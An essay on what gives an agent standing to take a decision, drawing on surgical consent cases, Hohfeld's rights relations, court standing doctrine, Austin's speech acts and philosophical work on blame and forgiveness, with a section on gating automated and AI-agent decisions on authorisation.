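# Standing to Act: What Makes a Decision an Agent's to Take

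## The question and the terms it needs

An agent has standing to do something or take a decision when it is that agent's place to do so. Lawyers use the word for a party's entitlement to bring a claim to court, and philosophers have extended it to blame and moral judgement. Most people have at some time told someone that a decision was not theirs to take, even though that person may well have been right about the matter. The philosophical problem is to explain what that reply means and when it is a good one.

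In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), the Supreme Court of Minnesota considered an operation that was, Brown wrote for the court, "in every way successful and skilfully performed". Mohr had consulted Williams, an ear specialist in St. Paul, about trouble with her right ear. He found a perforated drum and a large polyp and advised an operation, and she agreed after talking to her family doctor. She did not know that anything was wrong with her left ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, Williams examined the left ear thoroughly for the first time and found it in a worse state than the right, with dead bone in the inner wall. He showed it to the family doctor, who had come at Mohr's request and who confirmed the diagnosis. Williams then operated on the left ear instead. Mohr claimed that the operation had greatly impaired her hearing and sued for assault and battery, and a jury awarded her $14,322.50.

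The trial judge thought the sum excessive and ordered a new trial, so the appeal settled a principle and left the facts to another jury. If Mohr had not consented, expressly or by implication, and no circumstances excused the lack of consent, the operation was wrongful even without negligence or ill will. A patient who agrees to an operation authorises the surgeon "to operate to the extent of the consent given, but no further". Within that limit, Brown left the method of treatment almost entirely to the physician's judgement. Mohr had wanted her family doctor there to calm her nerves, and nothing showed that she had empowered him to agree to a different operation, so his failure to object did not extend the limit as a matter of law. Brown allowed for emergencies, in which a surgeon may treat an unconscious accident victim or extend an operation to deal with an unforeseen danger to life or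 health discovered during it. But Williams had found the disease by a separate examination, and whether it could wait was a question for the jury. The jury could consider the benefit of the operation and the surgeon's good faith to reduce the damages, but not to decide whether the decision had been his to take.

If Mohr had not consented, then Williams lacked standing with respect to the left ear. The case also helps to define related terms. An agent's *domain* is the bounded set of matters, acts, persons and times over which it has standing. On Mohr's account, Williams's domain covered one operation on one ear. *Competence* is the ability to do a task well, which Williams had. *Confidence* is how sure an agent is, or the probability a system assigns to its own answer. A second doctor's agreement presumably made Williams more confident. *Relevance* is the bearing that an agent's knowledge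 or interests have on a matter, and what Williams had just seen was more relevant to the left ear than anything Mohr knew. A *stake* is what an agent stands to gain or lose by a decision, and Mohr had the larger stake because it was her hearing.

*Authorisation* is permission to act, given by someone entitled to give it, as when Mohr authorised the operation on the right ear. It is an event and one possible source of standing, which is the status that results. The case of the unconscious accident victim suggests that standing does not always require authorisation, because the surgeon may operate without it. Brown treated consent in such a case as implied, but the victim has not in fact agreed to anything.

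"Authority" needs more care because the word has two meanings. One is power over people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on political authority separates three elements of this power: justification for issuing directives and enforcing them by coercion, a power to impose duties on subjects by issuing directives, and a right to rule. The other meaning is permission to act. Lewis (1906) used the word in this sense in *Mohr v. Williams* when, restating the earlier ruling on a second appeal, he wrote that without consent the surgeon "had no authority to perform the operation". The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1919), in *Hohfeld on Rights*, described a related confusion in the law of agency, where one person acts on behalf of another, the principal. He called "authority" "very ambiguous and slippery" there because lawyers confused the dealings between principal and agent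 with the legal powers that those dealings create.

From here on, "authority" means only the power to bind other people by telling them what to do. Leave to act is called "standing", or "authorisation" where someone has granted it. Authority and the power to grant leave can belong to different people. A hospital's chief surgeon can order a junior to operate on Tuesday rather than Monday, but that order doesn't give the junior leave to operate on a patient's left ear. The patient can give that leave but can't order anyone to operate.

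### Hohfeld's four relations

Hohfeld's more lasting contribution was to distinguish four things a person may mean by claiming a right to do something, each of which puts the other party in a different position. Legal and moral philosophers now commonly use these distinctions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights describes the scheme as widely accepted, despite disputes about its details. Hohfeld called a liberty a "privilege" and gave "liberty" as its closest synonym.

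| Relation | What the holder has | What the other party has | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Someone owes the holder an act or a restraint | A duty | Your neighbour must keep off your land |
| Liberty | No duty to refrain from the act | No claim that the holder refrain | You may walk across your own land |
| Power | The ability to change legal relations by a voluntary act | A liability to undergo the change | By posting a letter of acceptance you bind the person who offered to sell you a house |
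| Immunity | Freedom from another's power | A disability, that is, no power | A stranger cannot sell your car |

Hohfeld's examples show that a person can have a liberty without a claim, or a power without a liberty. Suppose the owners of a shrimp salad tell a man he may eat it if he can, but do not agree to keep out of his way. He has a liberty to eat the salad but no claim that they let him. He wrongs nobody if he eats it, and an owner who holds fast to the dish does not wrong him. Or suppose a landowner has promised one person never to sell to a certain other. He still has the power to sell to that buyer, but as against the person he promised, he no longer has the liberty to do so. The sale would be legally effective and would also wrong that person.

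A statement about standing, such as "it was his decision", could refer to any of the four. Williams's case looks like one of missing liberty, since the operation took effect whether or not it was lawful, and the complaint was that he had a duty not to perform it. Someone who signs away a neighbour's house lacks the power to do that, so the house does not change hands. The phrase can also mean that other people must not interfere with the decision, which is a claim, or that they cannot take it away or reverse it, which is an immunity. Whether an act without standing counts as a trespass or a misfire therefore depends on whether a theory treats standing as a liberty or a power, and the two faults have different remedies.

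Consent involves two of the relations, because the patient exercises a power that gives the surgeon a liberty. Hohfeld insisted on distinguishing the liberty from the facts that create it, and held that "license" strictly refers to those facts. A liberty can also arise without anyone granting it. *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (Hohfeld, 1913) gives the example of self-defence. If one man assaults another by putting him in fear of bodily harm, the victim at once has the liberty to use enough force to repel the attack, without authorisation from the attacker or any official.

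### Standing before a court

The word "standing" comes from the courts, where lawyers still use the Latin *locus standi*, a place to stand. A court decides whether a party may bring a claim before it decides whether the claim is right. Scalia (1992), writing for the Supreme Court of the United States in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*, gives the standard American statement. The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult one another about projects that may harm listed species. In 1978 the government read this duty as covering projects abroad, but it later issued a rule limiting the duty to the United States and the high seas. Conservation groups sued to restore the earlier reading. The Court's opinion addressed only whether these groups could bring the claim, and left open which reading was correct.

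Scalia held that a plaintiff in a federal court must show a concrete injury that is actual or imminent. The conduct complained of must have caused the injury, and it must be likely, not merely speculative, that a favourable judgement would remedy it. The groups relied on two members. One had travelled to Egypt in 1986 and hoped to go back and see the Nile crocodile. The other had visited Sri Lanka in 1981 and meant to return to look for elephants and leopards, though she admitted under questioning that she had no current plans and that a civil war was going on. Scalia held that such "some day" intentions did not amount to an imminent injury. The groups also argued that anyone with a professional interest in a threatened species should be able to sue. Scalia objected that this would let a keeper of Asian elephants at the Bronx Zoo challenge the funding of a project in Sri Lanka, which he thought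 beyond all reason. A keeper's knowledge of elephants and concern for them did not amount to the required injury.

Scalia's colleagues did not all draw the line in the same place. Kennedy, who joined the essential parts of the opinion, would not rule out that a theory of this kind might succeed on other facts. Blackmun, dissenting, could not see why distance should matter to a zookeeper whose livelihood depends on a future supply of the animals. Stevens's opinion is more instructive here because it separates standing from the merits. He thought the plaintiffs had standing, but voted against them on the merits because he was not persuaded that Congress had meant the duty to consult to apply in foreign countries. Scalia ruled against them because he thought they were not the right people to bring the claim.

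Standing, which belongs to a party, also differs from *jurisdiction*, the range of matters on which a court or office can validly decide. A traffic court cannot grant anyone a divorce, because divorce is outside its jurisdiction. A family court can, but not if the couple's neighbour applies, because the neighbour lacks standing. American federal law ties the two ideas closely together, though they remain distinct. The Constitution limits the federal courts to "Cases" and "Controversies", and Scalia treated the plaintiff's standing as an essential part of that limit, so a court has no power to go further without a plaintiff who has standing.

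English law requires less. Under the *Supreme Court Act 1981*, now renamed the Senior Courts Act, a court may let an application for judicial review go ahead only if the applicant has "a sufficient interest in the matter". Judicial review is the procedure for challenging the lawfulness of what public bodies do. The phrase first appeared in rules of court in 1978, according to the Bar Council, which quotes the former judge Stephen Sedley's description of it as "deliberately elastic". It was still the test in September 2025, when the barristers Campbell and Parekh (2025) set out the law in *Standing*. Bell (2024), in *The Resurgence of Standing in Judicial Review*, explains that the test was left vague because the Law Commission feared a tighter definition would hamper the courts. The courts have since refused to equate a sufficient interest with a legal right or a financial stake. In one challenge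 to a quarry, summarised by the United Nations legal portal InforMEA, the objection was that the applicant owned no land and had no personal right under threat. The court said that he must be more than a busybody, but also that some apparent abuses of power give any citizen a sufficient interest.

An elastic test still excludes people. A federation of small businesses once tried to challenge the Inland Revenue for overlooking tax that casual newspaper workers owed. According to Oxford University Press' *Standing*, Lord Denning held in the Court of Appeal that the federation's members had a genuine grievance and so a sufficient interest, but the House of Lords then denied the federation standing. English judges also don't keep standing and merits wholly separate. Bell quotes a 2022 judgement that lists six factors for deciding whether a claimant has standing, the first of which is the merit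 of the underlying claims. This may be sensible case management, since a court has more reason to hear an applicant whose standing is doubtful if the complaint is strong. Standing and merits are still distinct, because whether a party is entitled to be heard does not settle whether it is right about the law.

It is less certain how far the courtroom model applies to ordinary life. In *Law, Fiction, and Moral Standing*, John (2023) treats legal standing as a matter of who is placed to call for a judgement and to have others respond to it. It doesn't depend on knowing enough or having authority to judge, since the plaintiff leaves the judging to the court. She finds this a loose but valuable model for morality, but concedes the strength of the opposite intuition, which she illustrates with Philippa Foot's phrase that on moral matters "anyone is to listen to anyone". The courtroom also differs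 from the operating theatre. The plaintiffs in *Lujan* wanted permission to ask someone else for a decision, whereas Williams made the decision himself and operated. A general account of standing has to cover deciding and acting as well as asking, and it cannot assume that whatever qualifies a person for one qualifies them for the others.

The rest of the subject is organised around two questions. The first is what standing is. It may be a liberty, a claim, a power, an immunity or some combination of these, or perhaps only other people's permission to disregard what someone without it says. The second is what gives someone standing, and the cases differ on this. Brown looked to the patient's consent. Scalia looked to injury, even though the statute allowed "any person" to sue, because he thought Congress could not give standing to people who had suffered no concrete injury of their own. A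 surgeon who finds a stranger unconscious has neither actual consent nor an injury of his own, but may still operate.

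## How standing differs from competence, confidence, relevance and authority

People who are told that a decision is not theirs to take often reply that they are good at such decisions, sure of this one, better informed about it than anybody else, or in charge. Any of these replies may be true without answering the objection. Two cases can show why, one in which a person has standing without the quality in question and another in which a person has the quality without standing. Together they establish that neither guarantees the other, though the quality may still be a condition of getting or keeping standing.

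### Competence

A father in a café shouts at his small son, threatens punishments and forgets them, and then gives in. A child psychologist at the next table would handle the boy far better. If she sent the boy to sit by himself, he might well calm down, but the father could still tell her that it was not her place.

The US Supreme Court considered a related dispute, over visits rather than discipline, in *Troxel v. Granville* (2000). Tommie Granville had two daughters with Brad Troxel, who died in 1993. Some months later she told his parents that she wanted to limit them to one short visit with the girls a month. The grandparents went to court under a Washington statute that let "any person" ask for visits and let a judge order them whenever they might serve the child's best interest. They asked for two weekends a month and two weeks each summer, and Granville proposed one day a month. The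 trial judge thought the girls would benefit from time with a large and loving family, and ordered one weekend a month, a week in the summer and four hours on each grandparent's birthday.

The Washington Supreme Court accepted that the statute gave the grandparents standing to ask. But it held the statute unconstitutional, partly because the state may not make significant decisions about the custody of children "merely because it could make a 'better' decision". The US Supreme Court upheld the result on narrower grounds. O'Connor, writing for four of the nine justices, objected that the trial judge had given no special weight to Granville's view of what was good for her daughters.

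O'Connor relied on the fact that nobody had called Granville an unfit mother, since the law presumes that fit parents act in their children's best interests. Competence therefore matters as a minimum. A parent who lacks it can lose decisions, but a stranger doesn't gain the right to make them by being more than competent. O'Connor also left judges some room to intervene if they give the parent's view extra weight, so her opinion supports the father in the café less firmly than the state court's does. Whether better judgement could justify ruling over other adults is a larger dispute, best known from the philosopher David Estlund's argument that knowing better does not make someone the boss.

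### Confidence

After two days of argument about a building contract, a judge finds for the builder, but with real misgivings because both sides have a case. A man in the public gallery is certain she is wrong. His certainty doesn't change anyone's rights, and the builder can enforce her judgement.

In *How to Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin gives examples of verdicts that take effect when the right person gives them, even if that person doesn't believe them or is mistaken. Someone who acquits a defendant while believing him guilty has still acquitted him, though insincerely. A cricket umpire who wrongly says "out" has put the batsman out, because the umpire's decision is final.

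Confidence still matters to whoever decides. A criminal court that is not sure of guilt should acquit, so a judge's confidence helps settle which verdict she should give, but not whether the verdict is hers to give. An institution can also make confidence a condition of acting, as when a hospital lets a junior doctor report on a scan alone if he is sure and tells him to call a consultant if he is not. The junior's confidence then limits what he may decide alone, but only because the hospital made that rule. A visitor who felt equally sure about the scan would still have no standing to report on it.

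Being confident that one has standing does not confer it either. Austin mentions someone who gives away something he wrongly believes is his. The mistake may excuse him, but he still had no standing to give it away.

### Relevance

A widow dies and leaves her flat and savings to her son and daughter, who have quarrelled for years. Her will names a solicitor as executor, the person who pays the estate's debts and shares out the rest. He inherits nothing and has barely met the family. A neighbour has overheard the quarrel from the start, and she knows which child lent money to which and what the mother used to say about the piano. If there are no instructions for the piano in the will, the executor, not the neighbour, decides what happens to it, even if her solution would be fairer.

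The executor has standing without an interest in the outcome, and the neighbour has knowledge without standing, so these two cases don't show whether an interest is enough to give someone standing. The son's case shows that it isn't, because half the flat will be his and he still may not sell it while the executor is administering the estate. Together, the three cases show that neither knowledge nor interest amounts to standing over the estate.

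A person can also have all the facts and be right that someone deserves blame, yet lack the standing to blame them. John reports the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's view that hypocrites, who blame others for what they have done themselves, lose this standing because their own record shows no commitment to the norm. John notes that not every philosopher accepts this description of hypocrisy, so the estate is the safer example.

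Relevance often allows people to take part in proceedings. The plaintiffs in *Lujan* needed an injury of their own before a court would hear them, and John quotes Kennedy, who explained that an actual stake ties the argument to concrete facts and realistic consequences. Witnesses take part because of what they know. If the widow's children sued each other, either could call the neighbour to testify. Her knowledge of the loan would give her standing to speak about it, but not to decide the case.

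### Authority

A patient of sound mind may refuse an operation that every doctor recommends. She has standing over her own body, but that gives her no authority over anyone else. The UK Supreme Court set out this limit in English law in *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013). Mr James had spent months in critical care and could no longer decide for himself. His hospital asked a court to declare that, if he got worse, withholding painful treatments such as cardiopulmonary resuscitation would be in his best interests. His family disagreed. According to the press summary of Lady Hale's judgement, the court could do for Mr James only what he could have done for himself with full capacity. Like him, it could refuse a treatment but could not order a doctor to give it.

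A refusal affects what the doctor may do, so the distinction between standing and authority is subtler than it first appears. A patient who withdraws consent halfway through a course of injections puts the doctor under a duty to stop. In Hohfeld's terms, she has exercised a power. That power lets her restore the duty he owes to everyone who has not consented, which is to leave them alone, but it doesn't let her assign him a new task.

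A judge has authority without standing when the defendant in her case is an old friend. Her court has jurisdiction and she was properly appointed, so the people in her courtroom must obey her. But legal systems commonly require her to recuse herself and leave the case to a colleague with the same legal powers. This applies even if she would be fair, because the losing side would have good reason to doubt her fairness. The kind of personal stake that qualifies a plaintiff to bring a case disqualifies a judge from hearing it, so the effect of such a stake on standing depends on the person's role.

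Someone might object that the duty to withdraw removes the judge's authority over these parties, so the example shows only that authority has limits. The objection would succeed if any judgement she gave after failing to withdraw were void from the start. But if the parties had to obey it until a higher court set it aside, she would have had authority without standing, because she could bind them but had a duty not to. She would then resemble Hohfeld's landowner, who could sell to a buyer he had promised to refuse.

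### Acts that fail

Some acts fail when the wrong person performs them. Austin imagines walking up to a new ship, smashing the bottle against the stem and announcing "I name this ship the *Mr. Stalin*", though nobody chose him to name it. He expects everyone to agree that the ship has not been named, even if he used the right words and its owners had intended that name.

When someone without standing tries to name a ship, Austin calls the attempt a misfire. Naming a ship depends on an accepted procedure that only the appropriate people can use. If anyone else uses it, the purported act is void, as it is when a ship's purser conducts a wedding in place of the captain. In what Austin calls an abuse, the act is hollow but not void, so a man who promises without intending to keep his word has still promised. A void act can still have consequences. The bottle smashed against the ship is still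 broken, and a bigamist who goes through a second wedding has committed bigamy although he has not married twice.

Austin saw that one could describe the fault at the dockside in other ways, for instance by saying that the impostor had skipped an earlier step in the procedure, his appointment. He thought the choice of description mattered little. How far the example extends matters more, because only an act that depends on a convention can misfire. Williams's operation on Mohr's left ear could not misfire, because no rule can make an incision void.

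### Standing as a gate

In these cases, more of the other quality would not have helped. An even better psychologist would be no closer to having standing over the boy, and an even surer spectator would be no closer to deciding the contract case. Standing seems to be a requirement rather than one consideration to weigh among several, so strength in other qualities cannot make up for its absence. Austin likewise holds that the question of whether advice is good or bad does not arise if the speaker is in no position to give it.

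Gadi Lavi, an independent researcher with his own protocol, DECIMAG, tries to express the difference mathematically in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* (April 2026). He proposes a "Right-to-Act" rule for software that takes decisions with outside effects, such as suspending a user's account, but doesn't disclose how he implements it. Each kind of decision has a list of required conditions, C₁ to Cₙ, and each condition either holds (1) or fails (0). The software may carry out a decision *a* only if Cᵢ(*a*) = 1 for every condition on the list. Otherwise it defers the decision, passes it to a person or asks for more information.

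Lavi contrasts this with a scoring rule. Here each signal xᵢ takes a value between 0 and 1 and has a weight wᵢ that is zero or more. The software acts when the weighted sum reaches a threshold θ:

S(*a*) = w₁x₁(*a*) + w₂x₂(*a*) + … + wₘxₘ(*a*) ≥ θ

In Lavi's example, a platform's system proposes to disable an account because of automated flags, similarity to known abuse, the model's high confidence and the account's history. Nobody has checked the context, and the real cause may be a compromised device or a campaign of coordinated reports. Lavi distinguishes this failure from missing authorisation, but the arithmetic is the same for both, and authorisation bears more directly on standing. Suppose the platform gives a weight of 0.3 to flags, 0.2 to similarity, 0.3 to the model's confidence and 0.2 to authorisation, with a threshold of 0.75. If the first three signals are at their maximum and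 nobody has authorised the action, the score is 0.8 and the system disables the account. If authorisation were a gate, meaning a required condition instead of a weighted factor, the system could not disable the account without it.

Lavi offers a theorem that a scoring system is not equivalent to a gate when at least one condition must hold individually. To prove it, he constructs a decision in which the required condition fails but the other signals are high enough to reach the threshold. The scoring system allows this decision, while the gate refuses it. He adds a corollary that no choice of weights can fix this unless the scoring system becomes an explicit system of hard constraints.

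The proof assumes that the other signals can reach the threshold without authorisation, but this depends on the weights. With authorisation's weight raised to 0.3 and the others cut to a total of 0.7, the other signals can no longer reach the threshold on their own.

| | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Similarity | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Model confidence | 0.3 | 0.3 |
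| Authorisation | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Highest score without authorisation | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Result at a threshold of 0.75 | Account suspended | Suspension refused |

Under the second weighting, the score cannot reach the threshold without authorisation, but flags, similarity and confidence can still make up for one another. A condition acts as a gate in this way whenever the other weights add up to less than the threshold, because no signal exceeds 1. If the weights total 1, the condition needs a weight greater than 1 − θ, which here is 0.25.

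Voting rules have long used the same device. *A toric approach to social choice theory* (Turna and Wormleighton, 2026) defines a voter with a veto as one who belongs to every winning coalition, which makes that voter's agreement a gate. Leaving abstentions aside, a substantive resolution of the UN Security Council needs nine votes out of fifteen, including those of all five permanent members. This rule can be written as a score by giving each permanent member a weight of 7 and each of the other ten a weight of 1, and requiring a total of 39. If one permanent member votes no, the other fourteen members can reach only 38.

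Even Lavi's own rule is a score. *Characterization of threshold functions* (Freixas, Freixas and Kurz, 2016) describes the rules that give every voter one vote and require *k* votes out of *n*. When *k* equals *n*, everyone must agree. In the same way, a system can count the conditions that hold and act only when the count reaches *n*. The theorem therefore holds for some scoring systems but not all. The proviso in the corollary doesn't fix this, because if every weighting that blocks compensation counts as a system of hard constraints, the corollary is true by definition and rules out no weights.

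Lavi does have one point in his favour, because his signals are graded and a partial authorisation could pass under the second weighting. With everything else at its maximum, the score is 0.7 plus 0.3 times the authorisation signal, which reaches 0.75 once that signal is one sixth. The weighting is a reliable gate only if the platform records authorisation as yes or no.

A single score also can't express every rule. Freixas and colleagues describe a family of two parents, Ann and Bob, and two children, Claire and Dylan, who adopt a weekend plan if at least one parent and at least one child agree. Ann and Claire can pass a plan, and so can Bob and Dylan, so the four weights must total at least twice the threshold. But the two parents can't pass a plan alone, and neither can the two children, so the total must also be less than twice the threshold. No weights meet both conditions. A hospital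 that required consent from the patient or her proxy, and agreement from either of two surgeons, would have the same kind of rule. It could still use two scores and require a proposal to pass both. Freixas and colleagues point out that combinations of scores can express every voting rule of the general type they study, in which extra support never defeats a proposal.

An engineer still has good reason to write the gate separately. If the platform with the second weighting later adds a fifth signal with a weight of 0.1 and leaves the threshold unchanged, the signals other than authorisation can together reach 0.8. Authorisation is then no longer required, though no one decided to remove the requirement. Lavi also argues that a separate condition makes decisions easier to audit, because the record of a refusal shows which requirement failed.

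A score can work as a gate, so the two differ in how a rule treats a missing condition, not in the formula. Calling standing a gate means that no amount of competence, confidence, relevance or authority makes up for its absence. That claim can be stated precisely in mathematics, but the support for it has to come from cases, and the cases are mixed. O'Connor gives a parent's view "special weight", which other considerations can outweigh, and emergencies challenge the claim in a different way. John argues that moral standing, unlike legal standing, comes in degrees, so people should ask how loudly and confidently to press a judgement as well as whether to make it. That is plausible for criticism, which a person can soften, but it fits less well when someone must either operate or not.

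A system can also combine gates and weights. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes that an AI agent's principal set a ceiling on what the agent may do, which Shajari, an independent researcher, calls its "authority". Below that ceiling, the agent's permission shrinks and recovers with the evidence that it is fit for current conditions. A trading agent tested in orderly markets might have to seek human approval for each trade during a severe disruption and regain its freedom later. No evidence of fitness can raise its permission above the ceiling, just as no skill in child-rearing would have entitled a stranger to make Granville's decisions. Shajari has tried the scheme only in controlled tests with a simulated broker. They show that software can enforce such a ceiling in one domain, but do not address who is entitled to set it.

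## What kind of thing standing is, and whether it exists

Calling standing a gate describes what happens when someone lacks it, but not what they lack. Austin's impostor failed to name the ship, but Williams did operate on the ear, though he had no permission to touch it. Some philosophers treat standing as a power, so that an act attempted without it fails. Others think it concerns what the recipient of the act may disregard. Private law offers another candidate, the power to enforce a right, which someone other than the right's holder may have. Sceptics think the word adds nothing to what people could say without it.

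### Blame and forgiveness

Emeko has been having an affair. His wife, Kimiko, finds out from a message on his phone and asks him to leave. He goes to his friend Zane for sympathy, but Zane, who has also cheated on a partner and never shown remorse, reproaches him. Emeko replies that he doesn't have to take this from Zane, of all people. Later Kimiko tells him she can't bring herself to forgive him. He gets drunk and begs a bartender to say he is forgiven, and the bartender does.

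Fritz and Miller (2022), in *A Standing Asymmetry Between Blame and Forgiveness*, use these scenes to illustrate a difference that most philosophers had accepted without explaining. Zane blamed Emeko even though he had no standing to do so, but the bartender's words, whatever they were, didn't amount to forgiving Emeko because he had no standing to forgive him.

Forgiving is therefore like naming a ship. One natural explanation is that forgiving someone means exercising a *normative power*, the moral counterpart of Hohfeld's legal powers, and that the bartender has no such power over Kimiko's grievance.

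Blame needs a different explanation, and Fritz and Miller look for one among Hohfeld's four relations. They rule out a claim, which concerns what somebody else must do, and an immunity, which protects a right from change, because blaming is something the blamer does. That leaves a liberty or a power. They favour a liberty. Kimiko has no duty not to blame Emeko, whereas Zane apparently has one because of his hypocrisy. They are unsure whether standing is this liberty or only something a person needs in order to have it.

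Fritz and Miller take seriously an objection from the philosopher Matt King. People who complain of meddling assume that only a few friends or relatives may blame, while people who complain of hypocrisy assume that almost everyone except the hypocrite may. It is hard to see how one liberty could be both so rare and so common. Fritz and Miller tentatively answer that everyone starts with a right to blame, which is defeated by hypocrisy in one case and perhaps by privacy in the other. This answer is workable, but if privacy defeats the right by outweighing it, then whether someone has standing depends on weighing after all. That would make standing to blame less like a precondition, settled before any weighing, than it seemed.

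Forgiveness may not be so simple either. *Forgiving the Mote in Your Sister's Eye* defends the view that if hypocrites can lack standing to blame, they can also lack standing to forgive, and that their forgiveness is then to some extent wrongful. Suppose Kimiko had also had an affair, which she did not regret, and she forgave Emeko for his. He might well resent it, but it would be odd to say that he was still unforgiven, since nobody was better placed to forgive him. Like Hohfeld's landowner, she would have the power but not the liberty to use it. "Standing to forgive" would then cover both the power to forgive and the liberty to use it, and the bartender's problem is that he lacks the power.

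### The power to enforce a right

Liau (2023), in *Standing in Private Law*, argues that private law, which covers disputes over such things as contracts and injuries, has a standing requirement that lawyers have overlooked. If you owe me money, for example, I can sue you, and no judge asks whether I have a sufficient interest. Liau argues that lawyers miss the requirement because they use the word "right" both for the right itself and for the ability to enforce it. The same person usually has both, so lawyers usually treat the question of who has a right and the question of who can enforce it as having one answer.

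On Liau's account, standing is a power in Hohfeld's sense: the power to hold someone accountable before a court. It is not a claim against the defendant, the court or the state, though lawyers often call it a "right to sue". It also differs from the court's own power to make orders. He argues that, as a general rule in English private law, only the person who holds a right has standing to sue to enforce it. This rule is so familiar that it is hard to notice without looking at its exceptions.

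Liau calls the exceptions "right-less enforcers", people with standing to enforce a right that belongs to somebody else. If X has a right to damages and the law lets Y bring the claim, any money Y wins goes to X. The defendant still owes the same thing to the same person, and only the enforcer has changed. In exceptional cases, for example, trust law lets a beneficiary enforce the trustee's right against an outsider. He thinks that such arrangements need a justification, and he finds three kinds: the right-holder consents, is unable to decide (as an infant is), or holds the right for other people's benefit. The third applies to the solicitor who administers the widow's estate, because an executor has rights that he must use for the children and not for himself.

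The separation also matters outside the courts, because it explains how a decision can be one person's to take even when the interests, or even the rights, at stake are another's. It also weakens one of Fritz and Miller's two reasons for rejecting a comparison between moral and legal standing. They argue that a friend of Kimiko's could properly blame Emeko, whereas, on a view they take from Marilyn Friedman, only an injured party may sue. Right-less enforcers are an unusual counterexample to that view of the law. Fritz and Miller's stronger reason is that someone without legal standing cannot bring a lawsuit, whereas Zane was able to blame without moral standing.

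Liau's reasons for the general rule are also more moral than procedural. If outsiders could enforce your rights, you would lose some privacy and some control over your own affairs, and you could no longer decide to forgive and let the matter drop. He doesn't think any single reason supports the rule everywhere, and he warns against pressing the analogy with morality too far, since morality has no judges.

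### A request that you may leave out

A friend asks you to drive her to the airport. In the past she has refused you similar favours for no good reason. Many people would think you can turn her down on that ground alone. Herstein and Malcai (2025), in *The Procedural Nature of Moral Standing*, find this puzzling, because a friend's request is normally a reason to do what she asks, and it is unclear how it can be all right to ignore a good reason.

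They ask about *directive reasons*, their term for reasons that one person intentionally gives another by a communication such as a request, and that exist because of that communication. Your friend's heavy luggage is a reason to drive her whether or not she asks. If she asks, her request is a further reason.

Herstein and Malcai think her request still gives you this further reason, because a bad friend is still a friend, although it would be simpler to say that her hypocrisy cancels it. If somebody asked why you drove her, "because she asked" would be a sensible answer. It would be sensible even if she never took offence, the friendship could easily survive a refusal, and she could have taken an Uber, so the answer is not just shorthand for her needs or feelings. You are also free to overlook her lack of standing and act on the request, which you could hardly do if it had no force.

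Her hypocrisy doesn't seem to be a reason against driving her that you weigh against the request. Once people notice the hypocrisy, they seem to feel free to disregard the request without asking whether the hypocrisy outweighs it. Driving a hypocrite to the airport also doesn't seem wrong, and may even be generous.

Herstein and Malcai conclude that you have permission to leave the request out when you decide what to do. They adapt the idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that some reasons and permissions are about other reasons. An *exclusionary* permission lets you disregard a reason however strong it is. Herstein and Malcai compare this with a rule that lets a court exclude illegally obtained evidence. The judge may disregard the evidence even if it is good, and the rule itself is not an argument for acquittal or conviction.

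Leaving a reason out is importantly different from acting against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trouble of the drive counts 3 against going, and your friend's need and her request each count 2 in favour. The total is 4 to 3, so you ought to drive her. If standing gave you permission to act against the balance of reasons, you could conclude that you ought to drive her and also that you may refuse. Herstein and Malcai think this is close to a contradiction, except where morality would otherwise be too demanding, as when someone declines to throw himself on a grenade to save others. If you instead leave the request out from the start, the total is 2 to 3 and you conclude only that you need not go. If her need were serious enough to count 4, you ought to drive her despite her hypocrisy, even with the request left out.

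Herstein and Malcai call the rule *outcome-neutral* because her hypocrisy is never itself a reason for or against the drive. This sense of "neutral" is narrow, since disregarding a request can only weaken the case for granting it. They accept that procedural rules affect results, as rules of evidence do, and claim only that such rules give no reason to prefer one result to another.

A critic could say that they have moved the puzzle instead of solving it. With the original numbers, all the reasons together still favour the drive, and you avoid that conclusion only by leaving one of them out. They reply that people often deliberate properly on fewer than all the reasons, and that this involves less tension than knowingly doing what the balance of reasons forbids. They admit that the permission can look like wishful thinking to the person who benefits from it, and they compare her to a judge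 who believes a man is guilty but must acquit him because the proof is inadmissible. The comparison helps only partly, because the judge gains nothing from the acquittal, whereas the reluctant driver gets to keep her afternoon free.

So they need an independent ground for the permission, and they offer several. One is fairness, since your friend has already wronged you by asking, and a duty to consider the request would add to the wrong. Another is a person's freedom to choose among morally acceptable options, which requests can reduce. Suppose you have saved a thousand dollars to fulfill a lifelong dream of seeing a World Cup match, and a friend in financial trouble asks you for the money. If her request obliges you to hand it over, you may no longer spend it on the match, just because she asked. This is a normal part of friendship when the request is proper, but Herstein and Malcai regard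 it as a kind of coercion when the request is improper. They compare the permission to disregard such a request with a landowner's right to repel a trespasser.

The philosopher Ruth Chang doubts that anyone needs excluding reasons. In an example of Raz's, you must decide at once whether to invest in a company, but you are too tired to study the prospectus. Raz treats your tiredness as a reason to exclude other reasons, while Chang treats it as an ordinary reason not to put yourself in the position of deciding on the merits. In the same way, your friend's hypocrisy might entitle you to stay out of any choice in which her request matters. Herstein and Malcai answer that you could have avoided the choice by letting the phone ring, but once she has asked, you face it. They concede that on one version of Chang's view the disagreement is mostly about terminology. On that version, both sides agree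 in practice that you may set the request aside.

Their account works well for reasons that people give each other by asking, ordering, blaming and so on, and they do not claim that it captures every use of the word "standing". Permission to disregard would not have helped Mohr, who could not deal with an incision by disregarding it. Whether Williams could operate is a question about his liberty, and whether the executor can sell the widow's flat is a question about his legal power. Permission to disregard explains how standing matters when somebody addresses you, but it cannot be the whole of standing, because many acts and decisions take effect whether or not anyone listens.

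### How people lose the standing to blame

Most philosophical work on standing concerns blame, and the recurring complaints are that the blamer is a hypocrite, was complicit in the wrong, or is meddling. In *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, Todd (2019) tries to show that the complaint of complicity is really one of hypocrisy, and that meddling is a separate complaint.

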